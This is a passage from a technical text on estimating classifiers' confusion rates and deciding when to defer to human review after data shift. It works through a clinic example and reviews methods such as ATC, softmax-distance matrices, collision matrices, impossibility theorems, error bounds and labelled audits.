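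They trained networks on each of three X-ray collections from different institutions and tested them on the other two. The average errors in percentage points were:

| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score averaging | 6.4 | 47.6 | 12.4 |
| ATC, single threshold | 6.4 | 23.6 | 16.0 |
| ATC, threshold per verdict | 2.8 | 14.8 | 10.5 |
| Difference of confidences, single | 6.8 | 19.2 | 14.6 |
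| Difference of confidences, per verdict | 3.6 | 15.5 | 18.8 |

Recall is the share of true cases that the classifier finds, so an error in estimating recall is also an error in estimating the miss rate. The best method predicted accuracy to within about 3 points but was off by 15 points for precision and 10 for recall. Its error in precision was below 1 point on data from the same collection as the training images, so most of the 15-point error came from the move to another institution. The paper gives no separate figures for the chance that a patient with a negative result has the disease. That risk matters most to the referral clinic and may be easier to estimate when the disease is rare.

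Flühmann and colleagues also created artificial shifts to find out when the estimates fail. For a covariate shift, they added white bars to the sides of the X-rays. In training, the bars mostly appeared on images with disease, so the networks learned to rely on them. As the tests included more images that broke this pattern, performance fell, and the estimates fell too, but by less.

All the methods became less accurate when the share of positive cases changed. In the training data, 38% of the images showed fluid around the lungs, and the tests varied this share from 5% to 95%. The estimates were close to the truth near 38% and got worse in both directions, especially for precision. Separate thresholds depend on the precision at the old class shares, so they go out of date just as the predicted-class rates do. Under a pure label shift, the clinic would do better to correct each score with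 the class ratios from the previous section before averaging. Flühmann and colleagues recommend that hospitals combine performance estimates with methods that detect a shift and identify its type.

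## Distances between softmax outputs as a measure of confusion

Another way to estimate confusion is to treat each softmax output as a point in space and measure its distance from the typical output of each class. If a malignant image gets almost the same scores as a typical benign one, the classifier is confusing the two classes. In *The Misclassification Likelihood Matrix*, Sikar, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2024) turned such distances into a table with one cell for every pair of classes. They proposed using it to decide, after the data have shifted, when to rely on a classifier and when to ask a person.

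### Building the matrix

The calculation has four steps:

1. Take the training examples that the classifier gets right and average the softmax outputs for each class. The average for class c is its centroid, μ(c).
2. For each test example of true class y, calculate the distance from its output s to the centroid of every other class, √Σᵢ(sᵢ − μᵢ(c))².
3. For each pair of classes, keep only the smallest distance, D(y, c). It belongs to the one example of class y whose output comes closest to the centroid of class c.
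4. Take the reciprocal of each distance and divide it by the total for its row: L(y, c) = (1/D(y, c)) / Σₖ (1/D(y, k)), where k runs over all classes except y.

Here each row stands for a true class and sums to one, and the diagonal is zero. Between the first two steps, Sikar and colleagues also adjust the centroids with k-means, a standard algorithm for grouping points, but in their test this moved no centroid by more than 0.0003.

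In the running example, let the benign centroid be (0.96, 0.03, 0.01), with the scores in the order benign, malignant, artefact. A malignant image with scores of (0.68, 0.31, 0.01) is 0.4 from this centroid. If no other malignant image is closer, D(malignant, benign) is 0.4. If the malignant image closest to the artefact centroid is 0.8 away, the reciprocals of the two distances are 2.5 and 1.25. Dividing each by their sum gives a malignant row of 0.67 for benign and 0.33 for artefact.

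Sikar and colleagues tested the matrix on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, using a small network with about 98.4% accuracy. They distorted the 10,000 test images in 12 ways, including fog, motion blur and pixelation, at 10 levels each, for a total of 1.21 million images including the originals. They chose the levels by trial and error so that accuracy would fall steadily. Average accuracy over the 12 distortions fell from 97.61% at the first level to 48.83% at the tenth.

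Sikar and colleagues then compared the matrix for the distorted images with an ordinary confusion matrix for the clean ones. Both showed that the network tends to read a 7 as a 2. But the most common error in the clean test set was reading a 9 as a 7, and that pair did not have a high value in the matrix for the distorted images. They attribute such differences to the much larger set of images behind their matrix. Distortion could have changed which errors are common. They had the true label of every distorted image, so they could have checked this by counting the network's mistakes on those images, but they published no such count. They also describe using the mean and standard deviation of each entry to check whether the same pairs stand out at every level of distortion, but report only the matrix for all levels together.

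### Why the entries are not error rates

Each row sums to one, so it doesn't measure how often the classifier misreads the class. If the classifier gets much worse and the distances in the malignant row shrink from 0.4 and 0.8 to 0.04 and 0.08, the reciprocals become 25 and 12.5, but the normalized row is still 0.67 and 0.33.

A row can even look the same for a classifier that makes no mistakes. Distances of 0.09 and 0.12 give 0.57 and 0.43, and so do distances of 0.9 and 1.2. In the second case the classifier has misclassified no malignant images, because with three classes an output that counts as "benign" can't be more than about 0.8 from the benign centroid.

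At best, a row ranks the wrong classes by how likely a case is to end up in them. The running example's classifier calls 10% of malignant images benign and 5% artefacts, so two thirds of these errors go to "benign" and one third to "artefact". A row of 0.67 and 0.33 would match this split, but it would match rates of 1% and 0.5% just as well. At the referral clinic, the risk that a case called "benign" is malignant is 8.1% with the first pair of rates and 0.9% with the second, and the cost-based deferral threshold of 4% lies between them.

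Even the ranking can be wrong, because a single image determines each distance. Suppose that the clinic has 400 malignant images, of which the classifier calls 40 benign and 20 artefacts. The closest outputs lie 0.1 from the benign centroid and 0.2 from the artefact centroid, which again gives 0.67 and 0.33. If the clinic adds one malignant image whose output lies 0.01 from the artefact centroid, the row changes to 0.09 and 0.91, although the classifier has called 40 malignant images benign and only 21 artefacts. The new image might be a labelling error. Adding more images doesn't solve the problem, since the minimum distance can only stay the same or fall. Classes with more images therefore tend to have smaller distances even if their error rates are the same.

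The calculation also needs the true class of every shifted image, which the clinic doesn't have. If the clinic used the classifier's predictions instead, the malignant row would lose its most dangerous mistakes, because a malignant image with a benign score of 0.99 would count as benign. The row would contain only images classified as malignant, and none of their outputs can be close to the benign centroid. When "malignant" has the highest score, "benign" has at most half of the total, so the output lies at least √0.5, or about 0.71, from the point where the benign score is one. The distance between any two outputs is at most √2, or about 1.41. If each centroid were close to the point where its own class has a score of one, every entry would fall between about a third and two thirds, whatever the real error rates were.

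Sikar and colleagues see the matrix as a complement to the confusion matrix, mainly because it gives a value even to mistakes that have not yet happened. In their clean test set, for example, the network never read a 0, 1 or 2 as an 8 or a 9, but the new matrix still gives these pairs small positive values. They suggest using the entries to find the most critical sources of error, decide where to collect more data and set thresholds for acceptable risk.

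The first two uses are reasonable. If the developers have labelled images but few errors, distances can reveal near misses that counting errors would not. The developers could also look at the image that produced each minimum, which might be mislabelled or of a kind missing from the training data. They should use the unscaled distances for this, since scaling the rows removes the difference between a near miss and a confident mistake. The third use requires a probability, which the matrix doesn't provide.

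### Deferring outputs far from a centroid

In *When to Accept Automated Predictions and When to Defer to Human Judgment?*, Sikar, Garcez and colleagues (2024) use the same distances to decide whether to accept individual predictions. For each class, they set the threshold at the smallest distance between the class centroid and the softmax output of any misclassified training image. The system accepts a new prediction if its output is closer to the centroid than this threshold, and otherwise defers to a human. Because no misclassified training image falls within the threshold, they expect the accepted predictions to be 100% accurate.

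The rule appears to defer very few correct predictions. In tests on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, it deferred only four correct predictions per test set, or 0.04%. The network used for CIFAR-10 was much larger than the one used for MNIST and had 99.04% accuracy.

This result depends on how the errors are grouped. For each digit, the paper's counts of correct and incorrect predictions add up to the number of images that truly show that digit, so each error is grouped with its true class. If the network reads a 7 as a 2, the distance is measured from the centroid of 7. As the benign example showed, this distance can hardly be less than 0.71, however accurate the network is. For all ten digits, the nearest training error in the paper lies between 0.69 and 0.72 from the centroid, so the thresholds mostly reflect the geometry of softmax outputs.

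In use, only the predicted class is available, so the system would compare a 7 misread as a 2 with the centroid of 2. If the network gave 2 a score of 0.99, the distance would be about 0.01 and the system would accept the prediction. With a threshold near 0.7, the system accepts almost any output whose highest score is above one half.

The thresholds do not perfectly separate correct from incorrect predictions, even with distances measured from the true class's centroid. For the digits 3, 4 and 9, the nearest test error is closer to the centroid than the nearest training error, so the smallest error distance in one sample is not a lower limit for another.

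Sikar and colleagues also examined stricter thresholds. At a tenth of the original threshold, the system would accept more than 97% of the correctly read 0s and 1s, but only 84% of the 8s, the hardest digit for the network. They leave the choice of threshold to experts in each field, who can weigh the errors against the extra human work.

### Letters and photographs among the digits

*Explorations of the Softmax Space* (Sikar, d'Avila Garcez and Weyde, 2025) measures the distance from a softmax output to the predicted class's centroid, which a system can calculate without labels. Only about 75 of the 60,000 MNIST training images lie 0.7 or farther from that centroid. The companion paper reports 926 misclassified training images for what appears to be the same network, so a threshold of 0.7 would miss at least about 850 of the errors.

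A threshold of 0.05 works much better on familiar data. It defers 8.2% of the digit images, and the accepted predictions include 632 correct ones for every wrong one, compared with 64 at a threshold of 0.8. If these ratios describe the same 60,000 images, about 87 errors remain among the 55,000 accepted predictions, and the other 840 or so are among the 4,900 deferred ones. About one in six deferred predictions is wrong, so a reviewer would find errors about eleven times as often as in a random sample. Some errors still have distances below 0.05, so excluding every known error would require an even lower threshold.

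Sikar and colleagues describe the graph with these ratios as test results in the text but as training results in the caption. The ratio of 64 to 1 fits the companion paper's training counts, 59,074 right and 926 wrong, better than its test counts of 9,838 and 162, which would give 61 to 1. The difference is small for this network because its accuracy is nearly the same on both sets. If a network had nearly memorized its training images, ratios computed on those images would make the same threshold look far safer than it is.

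To see what happens with unfamiliar data, they converted other images to the format of MNIST and passed them through the unchanged digit network. The table shows the percentage of images that each threshold accepts:

| Threshold | MNIST digits | Digits from another collection | Handwritten letters | Photographs of objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 97.4 | 85.5 |
| 0.5 | 98.7 | 93.1 | 83.0 | 52.6 |
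| 0.2 | 96.1 | 81.6 | 58.0 | 16.5 |
| 0.05 | 91.8 | 67.8 | 38.7 | 3.0 |

Any label the network assigns to a letter or photograph is wrong, because none of its ten labels applies. The strictest threshold defers 97% of the photographs but accepts 39% of the letters (1,106 of 2,860). The unfamiliar digits do have correct labels, and the same threshold defers a third of them. Sikar and colleagues do not report how many of the accepted digits the network classified correctly.

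Some of the letters that pass are well within the limit. One handwritten z lies 0.009 from the centroid of the digit 2. According to the companion paper, half of the correctly read 2s in the training data lie more than 0.02 from that centroid, so the network's output for this z is more typical of a 2 than its outputs for most real 2s. A threshold strict enough to reject the z would also reject most of the 2s. Some of these errors are unavoidable, since nobody can tell certain handwritten letters from digits by shape alone.

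Even a small share of such images can sharply raise the error rate. Suppose a system receives 900 ordinary digits and 100 letters. At a threshold of 0.05, it accepts about 826 of the digits, with one or two errors, and 39 of the letters. The error rate among accepted verdicts rises from about 0.2% on the digits alone to 4.6%, and the only sign available to the system is a somewhat larger number of deferrals.

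### How much the distance adds to the highest score

Distances use the whole softmax output, but on their own they add little information beyond the highest score. If there are ten classes and the centroid has a score of one for the predicted class, an output with highest score s is between 1.05(1 − s) and 1.41(1 − s) from the centroid. The distance is smallest when the other nine classes share the remaining score equally, and largest when one of them has all of it. A distance of 0.05 therefore means the highest score is between about 0.95 and 0.965. Neither paper compares the distance with a cut-off on the highest score, so the experiments don't show whether the distance is better for choosing which cases to defer.

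The little information that the distance adds can be misleading. An earlier section described two images with a benign score of 0.92. The first had the other 0.08 on "malignant" and an expected cost of 4, while the second had it on "artefact" and an expected cost of 0. With the benign centroid at (0.96, 0.03, 0.01), the first image lies 0.065 away and the second 0.086. The first is closer because typical benign images also score higher on "malignant" than on "artefact". With a threshold between the two distances, the clinic would accept the benign verdict on the possible cancer and send the harmless image to a person. The distance measures how unusual an output is, but unusual outputs aren't always risky. If the scores are calibrated, the clinic can calculate the expected cost of each verdict directly from them and doesn't need a distance.

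### Overlap in the data themselves

All of these distances describe one particular network. Some classes are hard to tell apart for any classifier, because the same input can belong to either. Friedbaum, Adiga and Tandon (2024), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification via Collisions*, call this a class collision. Their example is two patients with the same muscle weakness, tingling and blurred vision, one of whom has multiple sclerosis and the other a lack of vitamin B12. The collision matrix records how often this happens for each pair of classes. Its entry for classes i and j is

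S(i, j) = E[P(y=i | x) | y=j],

the probability that an input drawn from class j would belong to class i if it turned up again. Here the columns sum to one, as in the first version of the paper. The latest version uses rows.

An invented set of 1,000 images contains 800 smooth ones, of which 40 are malignant, and 200 irregular ones, of which 160 are malignant. The rest are benign, so 95% of smooth images and 20% of irregular images are benign. Of the 200 malignant images, 40 are smooth and 160 are irregular, so the collision rate from malignant to benign is (40 × 0.95 + 160 × 0.20)/200, or 35%.

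The most accurate classifier for these images calls every smooth one benign and every irregular one malignant, so it misses 40 of the 200 malignant images, or 20%. The collision rate is higher because, as Friedbaum and colleagues show, their matrix is the expected confusion matrix of a classifier that knows the true probabilities but picks a class at random according to them. This classifier would call one smooth image in 20 malignant, although benign is the more likely class for every smooth image.

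The collision matrix also depends on the class shares. If the share of malignant images rises from 20% to 50% and the images within each class stay the same, the collision rate from malignant to benign falls from 35% to 21%. The best classifier for the old data would still miss 20% of the malignant images. Under label shift, a collision matrix from the source data can therefore become inaccurate even though a classifier's true-class rates stay valid.

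Estimating the matrix requires labelled data. The obvious method is to average a model's scores within each true class, but any error in those scores carries over into the estimate. Friedbaum and colleagues instead train a model to predict whether two inputs belong to the same class, so n labelled examples give n² training pairs. Averaging the model's predictions over all pairs with one member in class i and the other in class j gives an entry of the matrix SᵀS, and a numerical search then recovers S. They report that this method estimates S more accurately than calibrated networks and other baselines do.

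To get a unique answer, the method assumes that a typical input from each class is more likely to belong to that class than to all the others together. Friedbaum and colleagues consider this reasonable but note that it can fail when some classes are much rarer than others. In the example, the assumption holds when 20% of the images are malignant. If only 5% were malignant, the collision rate from malignant to benign would be 63%, and the assumption would fail for the malignant class, which matters most.

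The collision matrix can help developers decide what to do about a high confusion rate. If two classes overlap little, further training on that pair should reduce the errors. If they overlap a lot, Friedbaum and colleagues suggest merging them into a broader class that the classifier can predict accurately. Merging benign and malignant images would make the program useless to the clinic, so a person has to review the images that could belong to either class. But a reviewer who sees only the same image faces the same limit, and can do better only with further information, such as the patient's history or a biopsy. The clinic cannot use the matrix to decide when to defer, because it contains no information about the classifier in use, and a poor classifier may confuse classes that hardly overlap.

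## Why unlabelled data cannot settle the rates in general

Every label-free estimate so far depends on an assumption about how the data have changed. The label-shift methods assume that each class looks the same as before, and score averaging assumes that the scores still match the true frequencies. More data or a better algorithm cannot replace such an assumption. The argument has four steps:

1. At best, the clinic knows everything about the source data, including the labels, and everything about the target images except their labels.
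2. If the shift can be of any kind, this knowledge leaves P(y | x) in the target data open, because the clinic never observes y there.
3. The risk behind a verdict is the average of P(y=j | x) over the target inputs that receive it.
4. Different versions of P(y | x) can therefore fit the same observations and give different confusion rates, so the rates are not identifiable.

### The same images with three different risks

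From the verdict shares of 49.5%, 38.5% and 12.0%, the label-shift equations gave a malignant share of 40% and a risk of 8.1% behind a "benign" verdict. Suppose instead that one in five of the patients whom this calculation counts as benign has a cancer that leaves no trace in the image. The true shares are then 40% benign, 50% malignant and 10% artefacts. The classifier calls 26% of the malignant images benign, 69.6% malignant and 4.4% artefacts, and it handles the other two classes as before. The verdict shares are

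0.90 × 0.4 + 0.26 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.495
0.08 × 0.4 + 0.696 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.385
0.02 × 0.4 + 0.044 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.1 = 0.120

These are the same shares as before, so the equations still give 8.1%. The true risk is 0.13/0.495, or 26.3%.

The error can also go the other way. Perhaps 30 of the 40 supposedly malignant images among the "benign" verdicts show harmless growths that look like tumours. The table compares the three cases for the 495 "benign" verdicts in 1,000 images, using the costs of the running example:

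| | Label shift | Hidden cancers | Harmless lookalikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly benign | 450 | 360 | 480 |
| Truly malignant | 40 | 130 | 10 |
| Truly artefact | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Risk of malignancy | 8.1% | 26.3% | 2.0% |
| Cost of accepting the verdicts | 2,000 | 6,500 | 500 |
| Cost of reviewing them | 990 | 990 | 990 |

The clinic should review the verdicts in the first two cases and accept them in the third. But the images, their scores and their distances from any centroid are identical in all three, so any method that uses only the source data and the unlabelled images must give the same answer each time. The review cost assumes, as before, that reviewers always find the true class. To identify the hidden cancers, they would need something besides the image, such as a biopsy.

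### What the theorems say

Garg and colleagues prove a general version of this result for accuracy. An arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the target data is identifiable if and only if the source data, the target inputs and the assumptions about the shift leave only one possible P(y | x).

If P(y | x) is known, the accuracy can be calculated from the inputs. To prove the converse, suppose that two versions of P(y | x) fit the observations in a two-class problem. Take a classifier that predicts class 0 wherever the first version gives class 1 a higher probability than the second does, and class 1 wherever the first gives it a lower probability. This classifier makes more mistakes under the first version than under the second, so the observations do not determine its accuracy.

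The result also applies to the confusion matrix, because accuracy is the sum of the joint rates on its diagonal. But the proof picks a classifier to suit the two versions of P(y | x), so it does not show that unlabelled data leave every classifier's rates unsettled. A clinic needs only the average of P(y | x) over the images that receive each verdict, which it could know without knowing the probability for each image.

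Garg and colleagues note that no single method can therefore be right under every kind of shift, and they illustrate this with two bell curves. In a numerical version of their example, each input is a single number. In the source data, the two classes are equally common, with class 0 centred on −1 and class 1 on +1, both with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier predicts class 1 for any input above zero and is right 84.1% of the time. In the target data, 20% of the inputs come from the curve centred on −1 and 80% from the curve centred on +1.

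If this is a label shift, 43% of the cases called 0 belong to class 1, compared with only 20% if it is a covariate shift. The accuracy is 84.1% either way, so even a perfect estimate of accuracy would not show which rate is correct. Garg and colleagues write that the two kinds of shift give different accuracies for every classifier, but one term in their derivation has the wrong sign, and this classifier is an exception. Their conclusion still holds, because the accuracies differ for any cut-off other than zero.

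An earlier theorem, in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010), concerns whether a classifier for the target data can be learned from labelled source data and unlabelled target data when covariate shift holds. In the paper's simplest example, the inputs are evenly spaced points on a line. The source data occupy the odd points, all labelled 0, and the target data occupy the even points, all labelled 1. Covariate shift holds because no point occurs in both datasets, so P(y | x) never changes. The two sets of inputs look almost the same, yet a classifier that fits the source data perfectly can be wrong on nearly every target case.

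The theorems add a second possible labelling, in which every even point is labelled 0. Both labellings fit everything the learner observes, and a classifier's error rates under the two always add up to 100%. For any learning method and any sample sizes, one of the labellings therefore gives an error of at least 50% with probability at least one half. A classifier with a 10% error under one labelling has a 90% error under the other, so any estimate of its error from the same observations must be at least 40 percentage points off for one of them.

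Ben-David and colleagues show that learning is possible when the source and target inputs are distributed almost alike and some simple classifier does well on both datasets. Covariate shift is then unnecessary, but it is not enough if only one of these conditions holds. Nobody can check the second condition without target labels.

The example relies on the datasets sharing no points. Ben-David and colleagues point out that two samples rarely share an input when there are far more possible inputs than cases, as with images. Any pattern of labels is then consistent with covariate shift. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner prove that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples a learner needs grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows.

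### Which assumptions the clinic can check

Label shift makes a prediction about the unlabelled images. If each class looks the same as before, the target images must be a mixture of the source classes:

p_target(x) = Σⱼ qⱼ · p_source(x | y=j).

The clinic can reject label shift if no mixture of the three classes fits the classifier's outputs. Suppose the classifier calls 93% of 1,000 new images benign, 3% malignant and 4% artefacts. The equations then put the malignant share at −6%, which is too far below zero to be chance. The classifier calls at least 5% of each class malignant, so no mixture could produce only 3%.

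Verdict shares alone are a weak test of label shift, because many joint shifts also produce shares that fit some mixture. The clinic can run a stronger test by examining the images in more detail. In the source data, 100 of the 735 images called benign were borderline. Under label shift, benign images become 0.625 times as common at the clinic and malignant ones four times as common, so about 84 of the 495 images called benign there should be borderline. If the clinic counts 250, something besides the class mix has changed, even though the verdict shares fit perfectly. Comparing the class shares that several classifiers give, as an earlier section suggested, also tests whether only the class mix has changed.

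Passing such a test does not confirm label shift. The images with hidden cancers and those with harmless lookalikes both pass every version of the test, because they are exactly the images that label shift would produce.

Covariate shift makes no such prediction. It assumes that P(y | x) has stayed the same, and unlabelled inputs cannot contradict that. Suppose the clinic does find about 84 borderline images, and knows only each image's verdict and whether it is borderline. Under covariate shift, the risk stays at 0.6% for clear images and 6% for borderline ones. The expected number of malignant images among the 495 is then 7.6, or 1.5%, below the 4% deferral threshold. Label shift gives 8.1% for the same images, and the clinic cannot choose between the two from the images alone.

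The clinic can check whether the source and target inputs overlap. If some target images resemble nothing in the source data, the source labels provide no information about the risk on those images, even if covariate shift holds. The importance weights described earlier also need this overlap, but they can fail even when it is present.

Ben-David and colleagues give an example of this in which the source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In one version of it, the true label is 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and 1 everywhere else, and the learner can only choose a cut-off, with label 1 below it and 0 above. The best cut-off for the source data is 0.7, which is wrong only on inputs above 0.9. If all target inputs lie above 0.9, weighting the source data to match them moves the cut-off to the top of the range, so the learner labels them all 1. The learner has the same data whether their true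 label is still 1 or has changed to 0, but weighting cuts the error from 100% to zero in the first case and raises it from zero to 100% in the second.

Weaker assumptions have the same problem. Garg and colleagues extend the corrections for label shift and covariate shift to cases where the assumption holds only for a summary of the input, such as a network's internal features. The summary must contain everything about the input that helps predict the label. Checking whether it still does in the target data requires labels that the clinic doesn't have.

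### Do real shifts behave better?

The theorems show only that bad cases exist. Real changes in data are seldom designed to fool a classifier, and several label-free methods have predicted accuracy well on benchmarks. Rosenfeld and Garg, in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, observe that the worst possible true labels would give the classifier an accuracy of exactly zero, which does not happen in practice. This is a fair objection to treating every value between 0 and 100% as equally plausible, but the clinic can't use it to work out how far its own shift is from the worst case.

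The benchmark results also depend on the kind of shift. On natural variations of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the accuracy estimates from ATC, the threshold method from an earlier section, were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points. Garg and colleagues also tested ATC on BREEDS, a set of tasks with broad classes whose subtypes can differ between the training and test data. On the task with 17 kinds of living things, the estimates were off by an average of 4.2 points with familiar subtypes and 11.4 points with new ones. On the task with 26 kinds of non-living things, the average error rose from 10.3 to 18.3 points. A classifier used at a referral clinic that receives rare tumours faces a similar shift to new subtypes.

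A small mathematical model in the same paper shows how ATC's success can depend on a hidden assumption. In this model, inputs have one reliable feature and one misleading cue that usually agrees with the label in the source data. Garg and colleagues prove that ATC estimates accuracy correctly however often the cue disagrees with the label in the target data. But if the reliable feature has a narrower range of values in the target data, so that more cases lie near the boundary between the classes, ATC overestimates accuracy. Good results when only the cue changes therefore don't show whether ATC will work when the reliable feature changes.

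Moreo's 2025 paper, *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, tests what happens when methods meet a shift they were not built for. It first proves that, for two classes, calibrating scores, estimating class shares and predicting accuracy are equivalent problems. A perfect method for any of them would solve the other two. For example, a perfect accuracy predictor could give the accuracy a₊ among the cases called positive and a₋ among those called negative. With a share v of positive verdicts, the true share of positives is then

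a₊ · v + (1 − a₋) · (1 − v).

So a clinic can't get around the impossibility result by first solving one of the related problems, because they all require the same missing information.

The paper simulated covariate shift by training three language models to tell positive from negative reviews on one website and testing them on mixtures that included reviews from another. This design does not guarantee that P(y | x) stayed the same, although the paper argues that the simulation worked. It simulated label shift by drawing test batches with random class shares from ten tabular datasets.

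Under label shift, LaSCal was by far the best of the four dedicated calibration methods and the only one designed for that shift. All four did markedly better than Platt scaling, a standard method that fits the scores to the source labels and ignores the shift. Under covariate shift, none of the four beat Platt scaling overall. The two designed for covariate shift beat it on the models trained on business reviews and tested on film reviews, where the shift seemed most severe, while LaSCal tended to do poorly. The procedure of Saerens and colleagues, which assumes label shift, also fell behind other methods. An accuracy predictor that the paper had adapted for calibration was among the best. The choice of method therefore matters a great deal, but the right choice depends on the kind of shift, and even when that is known, what a method was designed for is an unreliable guide to how well it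 will perform.

These accuracy estimates also tend to be too high. Rosenfeld and Garg tested four accuracy predictors on 11 image benchmarks and found that they usually overestimated accuracy, and by more as the true accuracy fell. A low average error can hide this, because the average includes many mild shifts where the classifier still works. A clinic relying on such an estimate would be most misled when it most needs human review.

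### A bound on the error instead of an estimate

One response is to estimate how large the error could reasonably be. Dis², which Rosenfeld and Garg proposed in 2023, does this with a second classifier, called the critic. The critic is trained to agree with the original classifier on the source data and to disagree with it as often as possible on the target data. The disagreement discrepancy is the critic's rate of disagreement on the target data minus its rate on the source data.

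If the critic's labels were the true ones, this discrepancy would be exactly the rise in the classifier's error. The method assumes that the true labels cause no larger rise than the critic does. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the target error is then at most

source error + discrepancy + √((n_S + 4n_T) · log(1/δ) / (2 · n_S · n_T)),

where n_S and n_T are the numbers of source and target cases. The last term allows for chance in the samples. Take the running example's source error of 10.5%, and suppose that the critic disagrees with the classifier on 3% of 1,000 source images and 25% of 1,000 target images. The discrepancy is 22 points. At δ = 0.01 the chance term adds another 10.7, so the error is at most about 43%.

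A critic that could give any label to any image would make the bound useless, because it could disagree on every target image. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore allow only linear functions of the network's internal features, or of the raw numbers it computes before softmax. Their reason is evidence from other studies that simple functions of these features can classify well even after large shifts. The table shows how often each method's predicted error was at least as high as the true one, and the average error of its predictions in percentage points:

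| | Predicted error high enough | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10% | 10.9 |
| Difference of confidences | 17% | 10.6 |
| ATC | 29% | 6.7 |
| Confidence optimal transport | 26% | 7.0 |
| Dis², internal features | 100% | 28.1 |
| Dis², raw numbers | 99% | 14.9 |
| Dis², raw numbers, no chance term | 76% | 8.9 |

An estimator that erred equally often in both directions would score about 50% in the first column, so the first four methods are too optimistic. Dis² is much safer, but its bounds are loose. Rosenfeld and Garg later used the true target labels to confirm, with high probability, that the assumption held on more than half of the datasets.

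They also note that it is likely to fail with training methods that deliberately make the source and target data look alike to the network, because these leave the critic less room to disagree. With networks trained this way, the bound based on the raw numbers held in only 75% of cases. This failure is easier to anticipate than those of the other estimators, because a user knows how the network was trained.

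The main drawback for the clinic is that the bound covers all errors together, and a limit on the overall error barely constrains the rate for any one pair of classes. A critic trained to label as malignant the images that the classifier called benign might give a bound for that one cell of the confusion matrix, but Rosenfeld and Garg did not test this. The critic would also need a simple rule that picks out the malignant images among them. No rule can pick out cancers that leave no trace in the image, so the assumption could fail for them.

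### How wrong the rate would have to be

A break-even analysis asks how far a rate would have to move before the decision changes. Let t be the deferral threshold, m the malignant share and c the share of all images that are not malignant but receive the verdict "benign". If the classifier misses a share r of the malignant images, the risk behind a "benign" verdict is rm/(c + rm). This equals the threshold when

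r = t · c / ((1 − t) · m).

With the source class shares, c is 0.725 and m is 0.1. At a threshold of 4%, the break-even miss rate is 0.04 × 0.725 / (0.96 × 0.1), or about 30%. The developers measured 10%, so the miss rate would have to triple before accepting "benign" verdicts became the wrong choice.

People who know the patients can often judge whether that is plausible. In an earlier version of the example, the classifier missed 5% of malignant cases of a common type and 55% of a rare type, which made up one in ten malignant cases. For the average miss rate to reach 30%, the rare type would have to grow to half of all malignant cases. A doctor might be able to rule this out for a hospital whose patients have hardly changed, even without knowing the exact miss rate.

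Watching the verdicts would be a poor substitute for that judgement. If the miss rate rose from 10% to 30% and the class shares stayed the same, the share of "benign" verdicts would rise only from 73.5% to 75.5%. In a batch of 1,000 images, a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

The margin shrinks quickly when malignant cases become more common. The table keeps artefacts at 10% and leaves the classifier's treatment of benign images and artefacts unchanged:

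| Malignant share | Break-even miss rate |
|---|---|
| 5% | 64% |
| 10% | 30% |
| 20% | 13% |
| 25% | 10% |
| 40% | 5% |

With a malignant share of 40%, the clinic should accept "benign" verdicts only if the miss rate is no more than about half its measured value. A clinic that trusts this share can defer those verdicts to a human with some confidence. With a share of 20%, accepting them is still right if the miss rate is 10%, but wrong if it is 14%. The developers' 100 malignant images are too few to tell these two rates apart, so a clinic with a share near 20% needs more labelled images to decide.

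## Measuring the rates on a labelled sample of the new data

The clinic can tell hidden cancers from harmless lookalikes by labelling a sample of the new images. It draws images at random from those the classifier has called benign, and people determine the true class of each. Each draw has probability P(malignant | called benign) of being malignant, so the share of malignant cases in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the predicted-class rate. The calculation uses neither the source data nor the scores, so it works for any kind of shift. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* that, for the same reason, a labelled audit can support guarantees for prediction sets under any joint shift. The draw must still be random, the labels must be correct, and the rate must not have changed since the clinic took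 the sample.

### How many labels are enough

The number of malignant cases in a sample of n follows a binomial distribution. The exact 95% upper bound is the rate u at which a sample would contain so few malignant cases only 5% of the time. If the sample contains none, then

(1 − u)ⁿ = 0.05.

An audit needs at least 74 labels to put the risk that a "benign" verdict is wrong below the 4% deferral threshold, because u is 3.97% with 74 labels and 4.02% with 73. At 2 units per label, this audit uses 148 units. If the true risk is 8.1%, accepting a verdict loses 2.04 units more than reviewing it, so an audit that leads the clinic to defer recovers its 148 units within 73 images.

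For a single batch, the clinic needs slightly fewer labels because each label also leaves one fewer case unknown. The exact number comes from the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement. If none of the labelled cases is malignant, 68 labels are enough for the batch of 495 "benign" verdicts and 54 for the 120 "artefact" verdicts. *SemReuse* (2026), a paper on reusing the stored results of natural-language queries, applies such bounds to each group of results and checks every item in a group that fails. The clinic could likewise defer every case in a verdict group that fails its audit.

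The clinic can use one sample of "benign" verdicts to estimate both the share that are really malignant and the share that are really artefacts. But if it wants all its bounds to hold at once, each must be stricter. A ten-class problem has 90 ordered pairs of different classes. If each bound has at most a 0.05/90 chance of being wrong, the chance that any of them is wrong is at most 5%. Solving (0.96)ⁿ = 0.05/90 gives 184 labels per verdict, or 1,840 in total, provided that none of the errors appears in the samples. The requirement grows with the logarithm of the number of pairs, so 90 bounds need about 2.5 times as many labels per verdict as one bound. A clinic that cares only about malignant cases behind "benign" and "artefact" verdicts has two pairs to cover and needs 91 labels for each.

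### When the sample contains errors

Suppose the clinic labels 200 "benign" verdicts and finds 4 malignant cases. The point estimate is 2%, half the 4% threshold, but the upper bound is 4.5%. The true risk could plausibly be above the threshold, so the clinic should keep deferring. The point estimate is especially unreliable in small samples. With 74 labels, a true risk of 5% would give an estimate below 4% in 28% of audits.

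The upper bound makes the clinic err on the side of review, which is the easier mistake to correct. If the clinic defers a verdict unnecessarily, it soon learns from the reviewers' labels that the risk is low, whereas if it accepts a dangerous verdict, it gets no further labels that would reveal the mistake.

Each malignant case in the sample raises the number of labels the clinic needs:

| Malignant cases found | Labels needed for an upper bound below 4% |
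|---|---|
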